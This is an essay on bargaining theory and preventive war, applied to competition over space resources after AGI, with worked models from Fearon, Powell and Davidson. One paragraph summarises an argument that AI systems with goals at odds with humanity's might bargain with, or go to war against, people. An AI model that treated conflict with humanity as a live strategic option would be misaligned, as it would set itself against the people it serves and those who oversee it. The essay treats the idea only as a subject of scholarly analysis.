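# Preventive Conflict over Space Resources After AGI: Shifting Power and the Commitment Problem

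## The bargaining view of war and the resources at stake

A preventive war is one that a state starts now to avoid bargaining or fighting later from a weaker position. It differs from a pre-emptive war, which answers an attack that the state believes is imminent. Political scientists' formal account of preventive war is based on bargaining theory. It applies wherever parties must divide something valuable while their relative strength is changing and nobody can hold them to a deal. Rivals on Earth may one day be in that position over space resources, which are the energy and matter beyond Earth, from sunlight and asteroids to other stars. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. It could put rivals in that position because whoever has it first might gain power over the others very fast.

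The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning in 2014. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a demanding version in which the holder can get its way across every form of power and keep that position indefinitely. They warn that no such advantage may be possible, since the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from a rival's retaliation to below a disastrous level. But a government can act on the fear of such an advantage whether or not one is achievable.

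### The inefficiency puzzle

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared. Whatever settlement ends a war, both sides would have done better to adopt it at the start and keep the lives and money they lost. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) took the central puzzle about war to be why leaders who know beforehand that fighting will bring losses don't reach a deal first.

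Two sides can both expect to gain more from war than they would lose and still prefer a peaceful settlement, so this expectation doesn't explain why they fight, though it is a common answer. For example, two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of taking all of it, B has a 40% chance, and the fighting costs each side 10. A side's war value is its chance of winning times the prize, minus its costs, so A's is 60 − 10 = 50 and B's is 40 − 10 = 30. Both values are positive, so both sides expect to profit from war. Yet A prefers any peaceful share above 50 to fighting, and B prefers any share above 30, which leaves A less than 70. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better than war for both sides.

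That interval is the bargaining range, and its width, 20, is the sum of the two sides' costs. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the costs *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are expressed as shares of the prize, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so it exists whenever fighting has any cost. Making one side stronger does not close it. If A's chance of winning were 90%, the range would run from 80 to 100, and B would get a worse deal but one still better than war.

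Fearon proved the result under three assumptions. First, there is a true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, neither side likes gambling, so each values half the prize for certain at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Disliking gambling widens the range of acceptable deals further. Third, the prize is divisible. The theorem shows that acceptable deals exist, but not that states will find or keep them. The rest of Fearon's article is about how they can fail to do so.

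### Why bargaining fails anyway

Sometimes the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its own chance at 60%, while B, which has a weapon A does not know about, puts its own at 65%. A will accept no less than 50 and B no less than 55, so no division of 100 satisfies both. Telling A about the weapon may not help. A has little reason to believe B, which would gain by claiming to have such a weapon even if it had none, and revealing the details might spoil the weapon's effect. Fearon calls this private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. His example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost sure of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own untested army, but it could not have shared that knowledge without weakening its plan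 of attack.

Commitment problems can arise even between sides that agree about everything. Both sides may know of a deal they prefer to war, but the deal fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and nobody can stop that side from doing so. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. They can have peace if the town has an effective sheriff, but otherwise neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. The prospect of a long future together does not help, because a man who has been shot cannot retaliate.

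International relations scholars call the absence of an enforcer above states anarchy, and Kenneth Waltz argued that wars occur because nothing prevents them. Fearon found this argument incomplete because force is costly, so one still has to explain why states do not settle. Anarchy causes war between rational states only where it blocks a particular deal. Two companies that expect their bargaining power to shift can sign a contract that a court will later enforce against the stronger one, but two great powers have no such court. A rising power can promise to be generous, but once it is strong it will be able to demand more, and its rival knows this in advance. If the coming shift is large enough relative to the costs of war, the rival does better to fight now.

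Fearon's remaining explanation is that some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be divided. He thought this logically sound but seldom convincing, because states can pay each other, link one dispute to another, or draw lots. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that an indivisible prize is really a commitment problem. The numbers above show how that can be so. Suppose A and B draw lots for an indivisible prize of 100, and A has a 60% chance of winning. Before the draw, A expects 60 and B expects 40, which is better for both than the 50 and 30 they expect from war. But if B loses the draw, it gets nothing, and it could still expect 30 from fighting. The draw fails because B cannot bind itself to accept losing.

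Powell also gave reasons for treating commitment problems as central. In the standard models of private information, a side that knew exactly what its opponent would accept would always concede it, however much it was. Britain in 1939 does not fit these models, because the more confident British leaders became about what Hitler wanted, the less willing they were to give it to him. Long civil wars are also hard to explain by private information, since after several years of fighting each side usually knows the other's strength quite well. In a later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell acknowledged that this shift of emphasis is a research bet resting on limited evidence. No theorem rules out private information as a cause of lasting conflict, and between real rivals the two problems will often occur together.

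Scholars dispute how well the theory can explain any particular war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a response to Fearon's article, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one crisis ended in fighting is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Fearon had already conceded part of this. Anarchy and private information are always present, so their presence cannot explain why some crises lead to war and others do not. The more useful question is what makes the mechanism stronger or weaker. Two such factors are the size of the shift in power and how much the two sides would lose by fighting, and both could be very different after AGI.

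### The size of the prize

Earth receives roughly one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that harnessing all of the Sun's energy might raise output by a factor of about a billion, if technology made this possible and raw materials did not run short first. Almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, according to *How to make the future better*.

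The usual proposal for collecting this energy is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Nobody has begun to build one. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the 46 people who had answered *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* (will_aldred, 2024) by November 2025 gave it a 0.3% chance. The bargaining problem remains even if construction is decades away, because states can quarrel today over who will be able to build a swarm in thirty years.

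Nearly all space resources are still unclaimed, and their value lies in the future. The law does little to settle who gets them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nations to appropriate celestial bodies. The signatories of the American-led Artemis Accords hold that extracting resources is not in itself appropriation. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, finds that reading hard to reconcile with the treaty's text, and China and Russia have declined to sign the accords. The Federation of American Scientists, in *One Small Step* (2023), found that existing space agreements offer neither recognised development rights nor any structure to enforce them.

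A prize this large also leaves less room for misjudgment if the costs of war do not rise with it. If those costs stay at 10 for each side and A's chance of winning stays at 60%, raising the prize from 100 to 10,000 moves the bargaining range to between 5,990 and 6,010. The range is still 20 wide, but it now covers only 0.2% of the prize. The combined amount by which the two sides can overrate their chances of winning before the range closes therefore falls from 20 percentage points to 0.2.

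This is not a forecast. In Powell's 2006 model, war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize, so the bargaining range stays the same share of the prize however large the prize is. A war on Earth would not reduce the Sun's output, which supports treating the costs as fixed, but it could destroy the industry that either side needs to reach space. People also don't value resources in proportion to their quantity. A government that faces nuclear retaliation may well care more about its country's survival than about the difference between one star and a thousand, and for such a government the costs of war remain enormous relative to any prize.

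### Who the parties could be

Fearon treated each state as a single decision maker. He set aside wars that leaders start because they enjoy the benefits while their citizens suffer the losses, though he thought such wars important. The parties in his model need not be states, however, and could be blocs. According to Forethought, the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, which no single country does.

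The parties could also be companies. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Space* (2026) describes how private innovation and investment are transforming a domain that superpower governments used to dominate. Forethought considers it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could outgrow the whole world. In practice, it may be hard to separate a company from its government. A Forethought podcast with the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discusses why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. Patell and Guest point out that foreign governments may treat a private firm's abilities as an extension of state power even when its links to the state are weak.

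AI systems themselves are the least familiar candidates. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to a conflict between humanity and AI systems that have goals at odds with ours, reason strategically, and hold roughly human levels of power. These systems would need enough collective decision-making to compete with states, but not a government of their own. Goldstein restricts the argument to the middle of the range of capabilities because, as one party becomes vastly stronger than the other, it loses less by fighting and has less reason to bargain, so a bargaining model explains little. The same limit applies to human rivals.

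### Three routes to an irreversible allocation

Most divisions of resources can change. Borders move, and poor countries catch up with rich ones. Space resources might be different, because whoever holds most of them could hold most of all resources. An allocation is irreversible if no excluded party can later undo it by force, growth or bargaining.

In Fearon's model, the winner of a preventive war imposes its favourite division in every later period. Real victories have rarely been so complete. But states have gone to war out of fear that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes, though it doubts that they would do so over AI.

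One side could also outgrow the rest unopposed. It could get far enough ahead and then take resources nobody owns, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Forethought distinguishes two possible effects of taking space resources. If a country with 60% of world output could take only 60% of the solar system, its share would stay the same, but its lead would become permanent because rivals who later caught up in technology would find the resources gone. If being first let it take 90% or more, doing so would itself make it dominant. Forethought does not say which is more likely, and it deliberately does not address whether other countries would use force to prevent either. Forethought's related essay *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario it calls speculative, in which the first project to build superintelligence seizes space resources and blocks everyone else from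 following.

The remaining route is an enforced agreement. In the leading example from Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), the United States and China agree on a fixed division of future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise prevail. Such a deal would avoid the waste of fighting, but it faces the commitment problem because no higher power could make either country honour it. Distance would make this problem worse. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* considers trade between star systems, where news of cheating could take so long to spread that reputation would offer little protection.

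Both peaceful routes depend on what the weaker side does while it can still fight. In the example with a prize of 100, B can expect 30 from a war today. If B waits and A's chance of winning rises to 95%, B's war value falls to 5 − 10 = −5, and A can take the whole prize without fighting. A would promise B 35 now to keep the peace, but B must consider whether A will keep that promise once B can no longer gain from war.

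## Why a declining power may attack a rising one

B's doubts about A's promise do not always lead to war. A can give B something now, while A is still weak, and B may still be able to get something from A once A is strong. B attacks only if the two together are worth less to it than fighting today. Fearon's 1995 article models this choice. The version below keeps its assumptions and adds the rising side's costs, which matter more than one might expect.

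### The declining side's choice

In each of infinitely many periods, the two sides divide one unit of resources. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next period's resources count today. If δ is 0.9, next period's unit is worth 0.9 today, the one after that is worth 0.81, and the whole stream, including today's unit, is worth 1/(1 − δ) = 10. Either side can start a war in any period, and the winner takes every unit from then on. The rising side would win a war now with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> and a war in any later period with a higher probability, *p*<sub>2</sub>. War imposes a one-time loss of *c*<sub>D</sub> on the declining side and *c*<sub>R</sub> on the rising side. Both sides know all these numbers, so neither can start a war by misjudging the other.

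Suppose the rising side's chance of winning a war is 40% now (*p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.4) and 80% a period later (*p*<sub>2</sub> = 0.8). The winner gets a stream worth 10, and each side loses 2 by fighting. The declining side's war value is 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 if it fights now, but 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0 if it waits. The rising side's war value increases from 2 to 6. War at either date would waste 4 of the 10.

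An enforceable contract giving the declining side 45% of every unit would be worth 4.5 to it and 5.5 to its rival, and both would prefer that to war now. Without a court to enforce it, the contract lasts one period. Once the odds have shifted, the rising side would still get 5.5 under the contract but could get 6 by fighting, so it will break the contract.

The rising side can offer the declining side all of today's unit, but no more, because future units don't exist yet. It can also make promises about the future, but the declining side will believe them only to the extent that the rising side will want to keep them. Fearon assumed that the rising side makes all the demands. Once strong, it will therefore leave the declining side exactly its war value, the least it will accept without fighting. In the example this is 0, so the rising side will take everything. Even with all of today's unit,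 peace is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 to the declining side, while fighting now is worth 4, so it attacks.

In symbols, the declining side attacks when

(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − δ) − *c*<sub>D</sub> > 1 + δ[(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)/(1 − δ) − *c*<sub>D</sub>].

The left side is its war value now. The right side is today's unit plus the discounted war value it will have next period. Multiplying through by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives Fearon's condition:

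δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > (1 − δ)²*c*<sub>D</sub>.

In the example, the left side is 0.72 − 0.4 = 0.32 and the right side is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, so the shift in power is sixteen times the threshold. The formula applies as long as the declining side's later war value is not negative. If it is negative, that side would rather accept nothing later than fight, so its choice today is between war and a single unit.

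In this model, the declining side may attack because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects to be attacked. It also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting next period rather than accepting worse terms, the rising side could not demand more, and there would be no reason to fight now. But it cannot make that commitment, because by then fighting will be no better for it than giving in.

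Fearon saw this reasoning in 1914, when German and Austrian leaders feared Russia's growing military power. Even without invading, a stronger Russia could act more boldly in the Balkans and unsettle Austria-Hungary from within. Russia might have gained from promising restraint, but nobody would have believed the promise. Fearon did not think this fear alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, and the fear made them more willing to risk being wrong. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong forum post, applies his theory to the period before one state develops superintelligence and treats commitment problems as a more serious danger than private information. The post calls the resulting war pre-emptive, but it would be preventive in the sense used here.

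### Who keeps what peace saves

The costs of war do surprisingly little to hold the declining side back. If war cost it 1 instead of 2, fighting now would be worth 5 and waiting would be worth 1.9, since it would get today's unit and then a settlement worth 1. At a cost of 2, fighting is worth 4 and waiting is worth 1. Doubling the cost of war therefore reduces the advantage of attacking only from 3.1 to 3.

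The cost of war deters a declining side only to the extent that the side would keep what it saves by not fighting. When the cost is 2 or less, it keeps little, because its rival knows how much it wants to avoid fighting and lowers its offer by that amount. Waiting saves only the difference between bearing the cost today and bearing it a period later. Costs above 2 deter more, because the rising side is by then taking everything and cannot lower its offer further. Each further unit of cost makes fighting less attractive, while the value of waiting stays at 1. Attacking stops being worthwhile when the cost reaches 5, half the value of the entire stream.

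The outcome therefore depends on how the two sides divide those savings after the shift. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, worked out the case most favourable to the declining side. However the later bargaining goes, the rising side will not accept less than its own war value, but suppose that it gets no more than that. The declining side then keeps everything else, which in the example is 10 − 6 = 4. Waiting is now worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, and since fighting is worth 4, it does not attack. The same algebra as before gives the condition for an attack:

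δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > (1 − δ)(*c*<sub>D</sub> + δ*c*<sub>R</sub>).

The left side is still 0.32, but the right side is now 0.1 × (2 + 1.8) = 0.38. Fearon's number, 0.02, is the low threshold, and 0.38 is the high threshold. If the left side is above the high threshold, the declining side fights however generous the later bargaining, because even the best offer it can believe is too small. If the left side is below the low threshold, the declining side has no reason to fight, even if its rival later offers the worst terms it can. Between the two, as in the example, the decision depends on how much of the savings from peace the declining side expects to keep. To stay at peace, it needs a later settlement worth at least 3.33, which is five-sixths of the 4 that peace saves. A rival with an 80% chance of winning a war would have to be unusually restrained to leave it that much.

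### Why a payment today buys so little

In the example, today's unit is a tenth of the stream's total value. If the discount factor δ is 0.99, the stream is worth 100 and today's unit is a hundredth of it. The next table keeps the probabilities of victory at 0.4 and 0.8 and varies δ and the costs.

| δ | Value of the whole stream | Cost of war to each side | δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> | Low threshold | High threshold |
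|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 0.392 | 0.0002 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20 | 0.392 | 0.002 | 0.398 |

If the sides become more patient and the costs stay at 2, the shift is far above the high threshold. Fighting now is worth 58 to the declining side, while the best peace it can hope for is worth about 23. Giving the declining side all of today's unit hardly affects the comparison.

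Space resources would make the disproportion worse, because almost all of their value lies in the future, whereas the model assumes the same yield in every period. Even if a rising side gave away everything it now has, it would give up only a very small part of what is at stake. This would not matter to a government that discounts the distant future heavily, but such a government would also see little reason to fight over distant resources.

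In the last row of the table, the costs have grown in proportion to the stream, and the shift again falls just short of the high threshold. Costs also grow in proportion to the prize in Powell's 2006 model, where war destroys a fixed share, *d*, of it. If both sides are very patient, the shift exceeds the high threshold when the rising side's chance of winning jumps by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a jump of more than 25 percentage points brings war. If it would destroy half, the jump would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible.

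That is reassuring about wars between nuclear powers if the destruction would be large relative to everything at stake, including resources in space. It also depends on the declining side keeping what is saved by avoiding war. If its rival would take all of those savings, a very patient declining side would fight over any sudden shift in the odds of victory toward its rival, however destructive the war. Waiting would not spare it the losses from war, because a later settlement would leave it no better off than fighting at that point.

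### Powell's general condition

Powell noticed that the same arithmetic underlies several kinds of conflict that scholars had studied separately. His condition needs only three quantities. One is *B*, the value of everything there is to divide from now on. The others are *M*<sub>D</sub> and *M*<sub>R</sub>, the amounts that the declining and rising sides can each secure by using force, whatever the other does. Peace is impossible if

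*M*<sub>D</sub>(now) + δ*M*<sub>R</sub>(next period) > *B*.

The declining side will not accept less than it could seize today, and the rising side will not accept less next period than it could seize then. If these two minimums total more than there is to divide, no division can satisfy both sides. In the original example, the total is 4 + 0.9 × 6 = 9.4, which is less than the 10 available. If the rising side's later chance of winning were 90% instead of 80%, it could secure 7 next period. The total would then be 4 + 0.9 × 7 = 10.3, and there would be a war.

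Subtracting *M*<sub>R</sub>(now) and *M*<sub>D</sub>(now) from both sides puts the condition in a form that Powell found more telling:

δ*M*<sub>R</sub>(next period) − *M*<sub>R</sub>(now) > *B* − [*M*<sub>R</sub>(now) + *M*<sub>D</sub>(now)].

The left-hand side measures how fast power is shifting. The right-hand side is the bargaining surplus, the amount the two sides save by not fighting. Bargaining must fail when the shift is larger than the surplus. With fixed costs, this condition is the same as the high threshold above. The 2006 article mistakenly omits the rising side's costs in one such case, but this makes no difference in the limit Powell considers there, where the sides are very patient.

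Powell proved that the game has no peaceful equilibrium if the condition holds at some point along every peaceful path. In a peaceful equilibrium, the two sides avoid fighting and neither would gain by changing only its own strategy. Wars can also occur when the condition fails, as they do in Fearon's model between the low and high thresholds.

One of Powell's illustrations is a model of coups developed by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. A poor majority is in power during a slump, when the rich elite would lose little by staging a coup. The majority would like to buy the elite off with low taxes, but one period of low taxes is not enough. Once the economy recovers, the elite would lose too much from a coup to attempt one, so the majority will raise taxes again. The elite therefore stages its coup during the slump. The structure is the same as the one described above, even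 though no foreign state or army is growing stronger, because buying off the elite would take several periods of low taxes and the majority will soon be strong enough to end them.

The condition also explains why a long shared future only sometimes keeps the peace. If relative power never changes, what the two sides can secure by force never adds up to more than the total, so the condition can never hold. Patient rivals can then sustain cooperation by threatening to end it. When power is shifting, patience becomes dangerous because patient sides give more weight to the period in which the promises will fail.

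### Striking first

If attacking first gives an advantage, power can shift between two sides even when their armies never grow. Suppose either side has a 65% chance of winning if it strikes first and a 35% chance if its rival does, and war destroys a fifth of everything. Striking first is then worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 52% of the whole to each side. A peaceful division would have to give each side at least 52%, which is impossible.

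Powell showed that a first-strike advantage creates the same problem as preventive war. A side that makes an offer instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, so its odds of winning fall at once by 30 percentage points. The gunslingers are in this position every time they turn their backs. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages alone had caused many wars. The powers of 1914 had been at peace with much the same weapons before July of that year. He thought such advantages more likely narrow the bargaining range, which makes any other difficulty harder to overcome.

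The two kinds of shift can combine. A weapon that could disable a rival's factories or satellites without warning would give each side a reason to strike now, in addition to any fear it had of the other's growth.

### Prizes that bring power

Space resources would also affect the odds of victory, which the discussion so far has treated separately. Energy and material from space could support more industry, which would improve its owner's chances in a later war. A concession would therefore weaken the side that makes it. Finland's leaders reasoned this way in 1939 when Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. They refused because they could not trust him not to use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union attacked.

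Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found that concessions of this kind usually do not lead to war. In his model, one state proposes a division of territory in each period, and the other accepts or fights. Each state's odds of winning a war depend on how much territory it held in the previous period. If those odds change smoothly with territory, and the states can divide territory as finely as they like, no war occurs. The stronger state takes territory in slices just small enough that its rival prefers giving way to fighting.

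A simple case, again with δ at 0.9, shows how the slicing works. Suppose that a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, that each state starts with half, and that war would reduce the weaker bargainer's payoff by 2. Its war value is 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3, so it would accept 30% of the territory if it could be sure of keeping that much. But with only 30% left, its war value next period would fall to 1 and its rival would demand more. Accepting would therefore be worth only 0.3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, so it would fight. If its rival asks for 2% of the territory instead, the weaker bargainer keeps 48%, and accepting is worth 0.48 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 3, the same as fighting, so it gives way.

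The declining power's position is slightly worse in the next period, and its rival can take another 2% of the territory. After fifteen periods, the declining power holds a fifth of the territory and its war value is 0. It then gives up the rest at once because a war would gain it nothing, leaving its rival with all the territory without any fighting.

Fearon showed that the long-run outcome depends on how strongly territory affects the odds of winning a war. If a little more territory greatly improves a state's chances, which scholars call offence dominance, the state that begins with less ends up with little or nothing. If additional territory matters less, concessions stop at a stable division from almost any starting point. These patterns hold under many bargaining procedures and do not require one state to make all the proposals. Fearon's theorem concerns whether states fight and does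 not guarantee how much territory the weaker one keeps.

War becomes possible again when small slices are not available. A small gain in territory may change the odds of victory sharply if it takes a state across a river or mountain range. The same can happen if the smallest possible concession is large. If war costs are fixed and states are very patient, any sudden jump in the odds leads to war if bargaining reaches it. Powell regarded that result as fragile, because fixed costs are negligible compared with the value patient states place on the stream of benefits. If war instead destroys a share *d* of the stream, the jump must again be at least *d*/(1 − *d*) to cause war, and he thought jumps of that size much less plausible than the small ones that rivers and ridges produce.

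Whether rivals could divide space resources gradually enough to avoid war is a matter of judgement. They could divide sunlight collector by collector and asteroids one at a time, which favours small concessions over war. The obvious candidate for an exception is the first industrial base in space that can build copies of itself from local materials. If having it a little earlier than a rival settled who would own most of the remaining resources, letting one side build it would be a single large concession that could not be split into smaller ones. Even then, the declining side would attack preventively only if it recognised the moment while it could still act.

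### Slow shifts and late wars

The examples so far involve a single jump in power, but growth is usually gradual. Krainin (2015) found that relatively slow shifts in power can also cause preventive war if they persist, and that the war may come after a delay. This result connects bargaining models with power transition theory, an older body of work on the long rise and decline of great powers.

Slow shifts in power can add up to a reason for war. Suppose δ is 0.99, fighting costs each side 2, and the rising side's chance of winning grows by 2 percentage points in each of twenty periods, from 40% to 80%. Each step is below the high threshold, but the declining side can foresee all twenty. Fighting today is worth 58 to it. If the rising side instead gave it every unit for the next twenty periods, that would be worth about 18. After that, the rising side could secure 78 by force, leaving the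 declining side at most 22, or about 18 in today's terms. The best possible peace is therefore worth about 36 to the declining side, which is too little to prevent war.

To see why war may be delayed, suppose everyone expects a large jump in power, but only in ten periods' time. Until then the odds are steady, and the rising side can keep the peace each period by giving its rival what one more period of waiting is worth, which is 0.58 of each unit in the example with a war value of 58. The declining side loses nothing by accepting these transfers and attacking just before the jump. So if the largest shift still lay ahead, a calm first few years of AGI would be weak evidence that the calm would last.

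### Whether fighting solves anything

Fearon's model assumes that war ends in total victory, which would end the declining side's problem one way or the other, but real wars often end differently. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) counted 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 of which ended short of total military victory, with both sides agreeing to stop while they could still fight. If the commitment problem still existed when they settled, then peace was possible despite it, and it can hardly have caused the war. An explanation based on the commitment problem therefore has to include some way in which fighting removed it.

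In one model, war is a series of battles between two sides that have limited resources and dispute a prize. They can bargain before every battle, but a side that attacks while its rival is holding back gains a large temporary advantage. Peace therefore requires each side to believe that a surprise attack would lead to a long and ruinous war. That threat is hard to believe, because after any battle both sides would prefer to settle quickly. But every battle uses up resources, which reduces the gain from a surprise attack. Eventually the remaining threats are enough to deter one, and the two sides make peace. By then both may be worse off than if they had conceded the entire prize at the start.

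Leventoğlu and Slantchev conclude that large, rapid shifts in power are not sufficient for war, since the size of the shift depends partly on what the two sides choose to do. Their model concerns surprise attack, but they expect its lessons to apply to economic growth as well. The model applies only imperfectly to space, because in it fighting makes peace possible by reducing what there is to gain, whereas a war on Earth would reduce only the two sides' means of reaching the resources in space.

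Their criticism applies most directly to a limited strike, such as one that destroys a rival's data centres or launch sites, because such an attack may only postpone the shift. In the original example, suppose that the declining side gets 0.6 of each unit until the odds shift and nothing afterwards. If it loses 2 units by striking and delays the shift by two periods, it gains only about 1 unit in return. The delay must last at least five periods for the gain to exceed the loss, and the same shift still follows. A government that recognises this may decide not to strike, or it may decide that only a much larger war is worth starting.

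Powell described a separate motive for the larger war, which is the yearly cost of holding a rival off. Most bargaining models leave this cost out. Suppose that two very patient sides together spend 10% of their resources on arming against each other, with no end in sight. Even without a shift in power, at least one of them would prefer a war that destroyed less than 10% of those resources and removed the need to arm. President Eisenhower raised the possibility in a letter to his secretary of state in 1953, while the Soviet Union was still building up its nuclear arsenal. He thought the United States could deter an attack, but feared that the cost of doing so indefinitely might drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship.

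### Two reasons for doubt

The rising side also loses if it is attacked, so it has a reason to limit its own future power. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why it does not do this to prevent the commitment problem. States have abandoned arms programmes and created demilitarised zones for such reasons, and in Fearon's model too, a rising state can gain by giving away some of the sources of its strength.

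In the original example, suppose that the rising side, which would otherwise win 80% of the time, could limit its later chance of winning to just under 47%. The shift would then be at the low threshold, so the declining side would accept today's unit and stay at peace even if it expected hard bargaining afterwards. The rising side would give up most of its advantage but end up with resources worth about 6, three times its war value of 2 if the declining side attacks. However, the limit must hold after the rising side has every reason to remove it, and the declining side must be able to see that it holds.

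Powell himself raised the other doubt, about how often power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus. In a later handbook chapter, he called this requirement very large and possibly suspect. A side that sees its position slipping can offset part of the shift by spending less on consumption and more on arms. The best statistical evidence he could find comes from American state governments, where winning a few seats can transfer control of a legislature. Parties that expect to lose control are more likely to pass laws that make their policies hard to undo.

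An ally who changes sides can have a similar effect between armed opponents. Powell cites a study by Fearon and David Laitin of 30 randomly chosen civil wars, which found that changes in foreign support were associated with the end of the fighting. In his 2004 article, Powell recalled having judged that differences in economic growth between states had been too small to cause war in this way, though he added that plausible numbers for such simple models are very hard to find.

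## How quickly relative power could change after AGI

Powell's doubt about economic growth as a cause of war fits the last century well. If two countries both grow at 3% a year, the ratio between their economies stays the same. If one grows at 5% and the other at 3%, the ratio takes 36 years to double, which gives the slower country decades to adjust. AGI could make such shifts much faster if growth began to raise the growth rate itself, so that the larger economy also grew faster. How far the leader pulled ahead would then depend mostly on how quickly its rival could copy it.

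### Growth that feeds on itself

In a Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Tom Davidson argues that AGI could make economic growth accelerate. Today a country can spend its output on more machines but not on more workers, because populations grow slowly. Once AGI and robots can do mental and physical work, a country can build workers too. More output then pays for more labour, which produces more output, and the growth rate rises. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

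He illustrates the idea with this equation:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub>/(1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*)

Here *Y*<sub>0</sub> is a country's initial output, *Y*(*t*) is its output after *t* years, and *k* is a constant. The growth rate equals *k* times output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose *k* is 0.001 and two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, and they neither trade nor copy each other's technology.

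| Year | Leader's output | Rival's output | Leader's share | Leader's growth rate | Rival's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 6% | 4% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 15% | 7% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 60% | 10% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% | 150% | 11% |

The leader's share of output rises by nine percentage points in the first ten years and seventeen in the next five. Its rival also grows richer, with output up two and a half times by year 15. But if a country's chance of winning a war followed its share of output, most of the shift in power would come in the last five years, after a decade of slower change.

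The equation cannot hold for long, because it makes the leader's output infinite after 16 years and eight months. Real growth would reach limits first, and the result depends heavily on where those limits are. In the example, the leader reaches 99% of combined output only about a month before its output would become infinite. By then its economy is almost 200 times its original size and doubling every three weeks. If the leader's economy stopped growing at ten times its original size, its share of combined output would peak at 86%, and the rival could then start to catch up. Davidson thinks an economy at the limits of technology could plausibly double in weeks.

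### What could hold a leader back

The example leaves out trade. When countries trade extensively, growth depends on the size of their combined economy rather than the size of each country's, so larger trading blocs grow faster. The United States produces about a quarter of world output and could not outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded with one another. With starting outputs of 25 and 75 in the equation above, the smaller side would have only 10% of the total after ten years. Davidson concludes that a leader needs more than half of world output, either alone or with allies.

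He thinks AGI could give one country that much. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70% of world output. A share of 25% cannot itself rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's did, it would go from 25:75 to 200:75, which is a share of 73%.

A leader would also need things that it cannot make. If the United States stopped trading, for example, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print computer chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have the same share of world output, and it might accept a temporary loss in return for lasting dominance. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten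 to withdraw to get terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

The later the leader breaks off trade, the faster it would make up the loss. In the example, cutting its output to a third at the start would delay the point of runaway growth by 33 years, while the same cut in year 15 would delay it by little more than three years. A leader that planned to outgrow the world would therefore have good reason to keep trading until its growth was already very fast, so its rivals could not take continued trade as a sign that it had no such plan.

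### Copying

Davidson is least sure about technological diffusion, the spread of techniques from inventors to imitators. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt techniques developed elsewhere. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on training techniques from American companies. Even a graph in OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 made similar systems easier to reproduce, because it showed that performance improved with more computation at the time of use.

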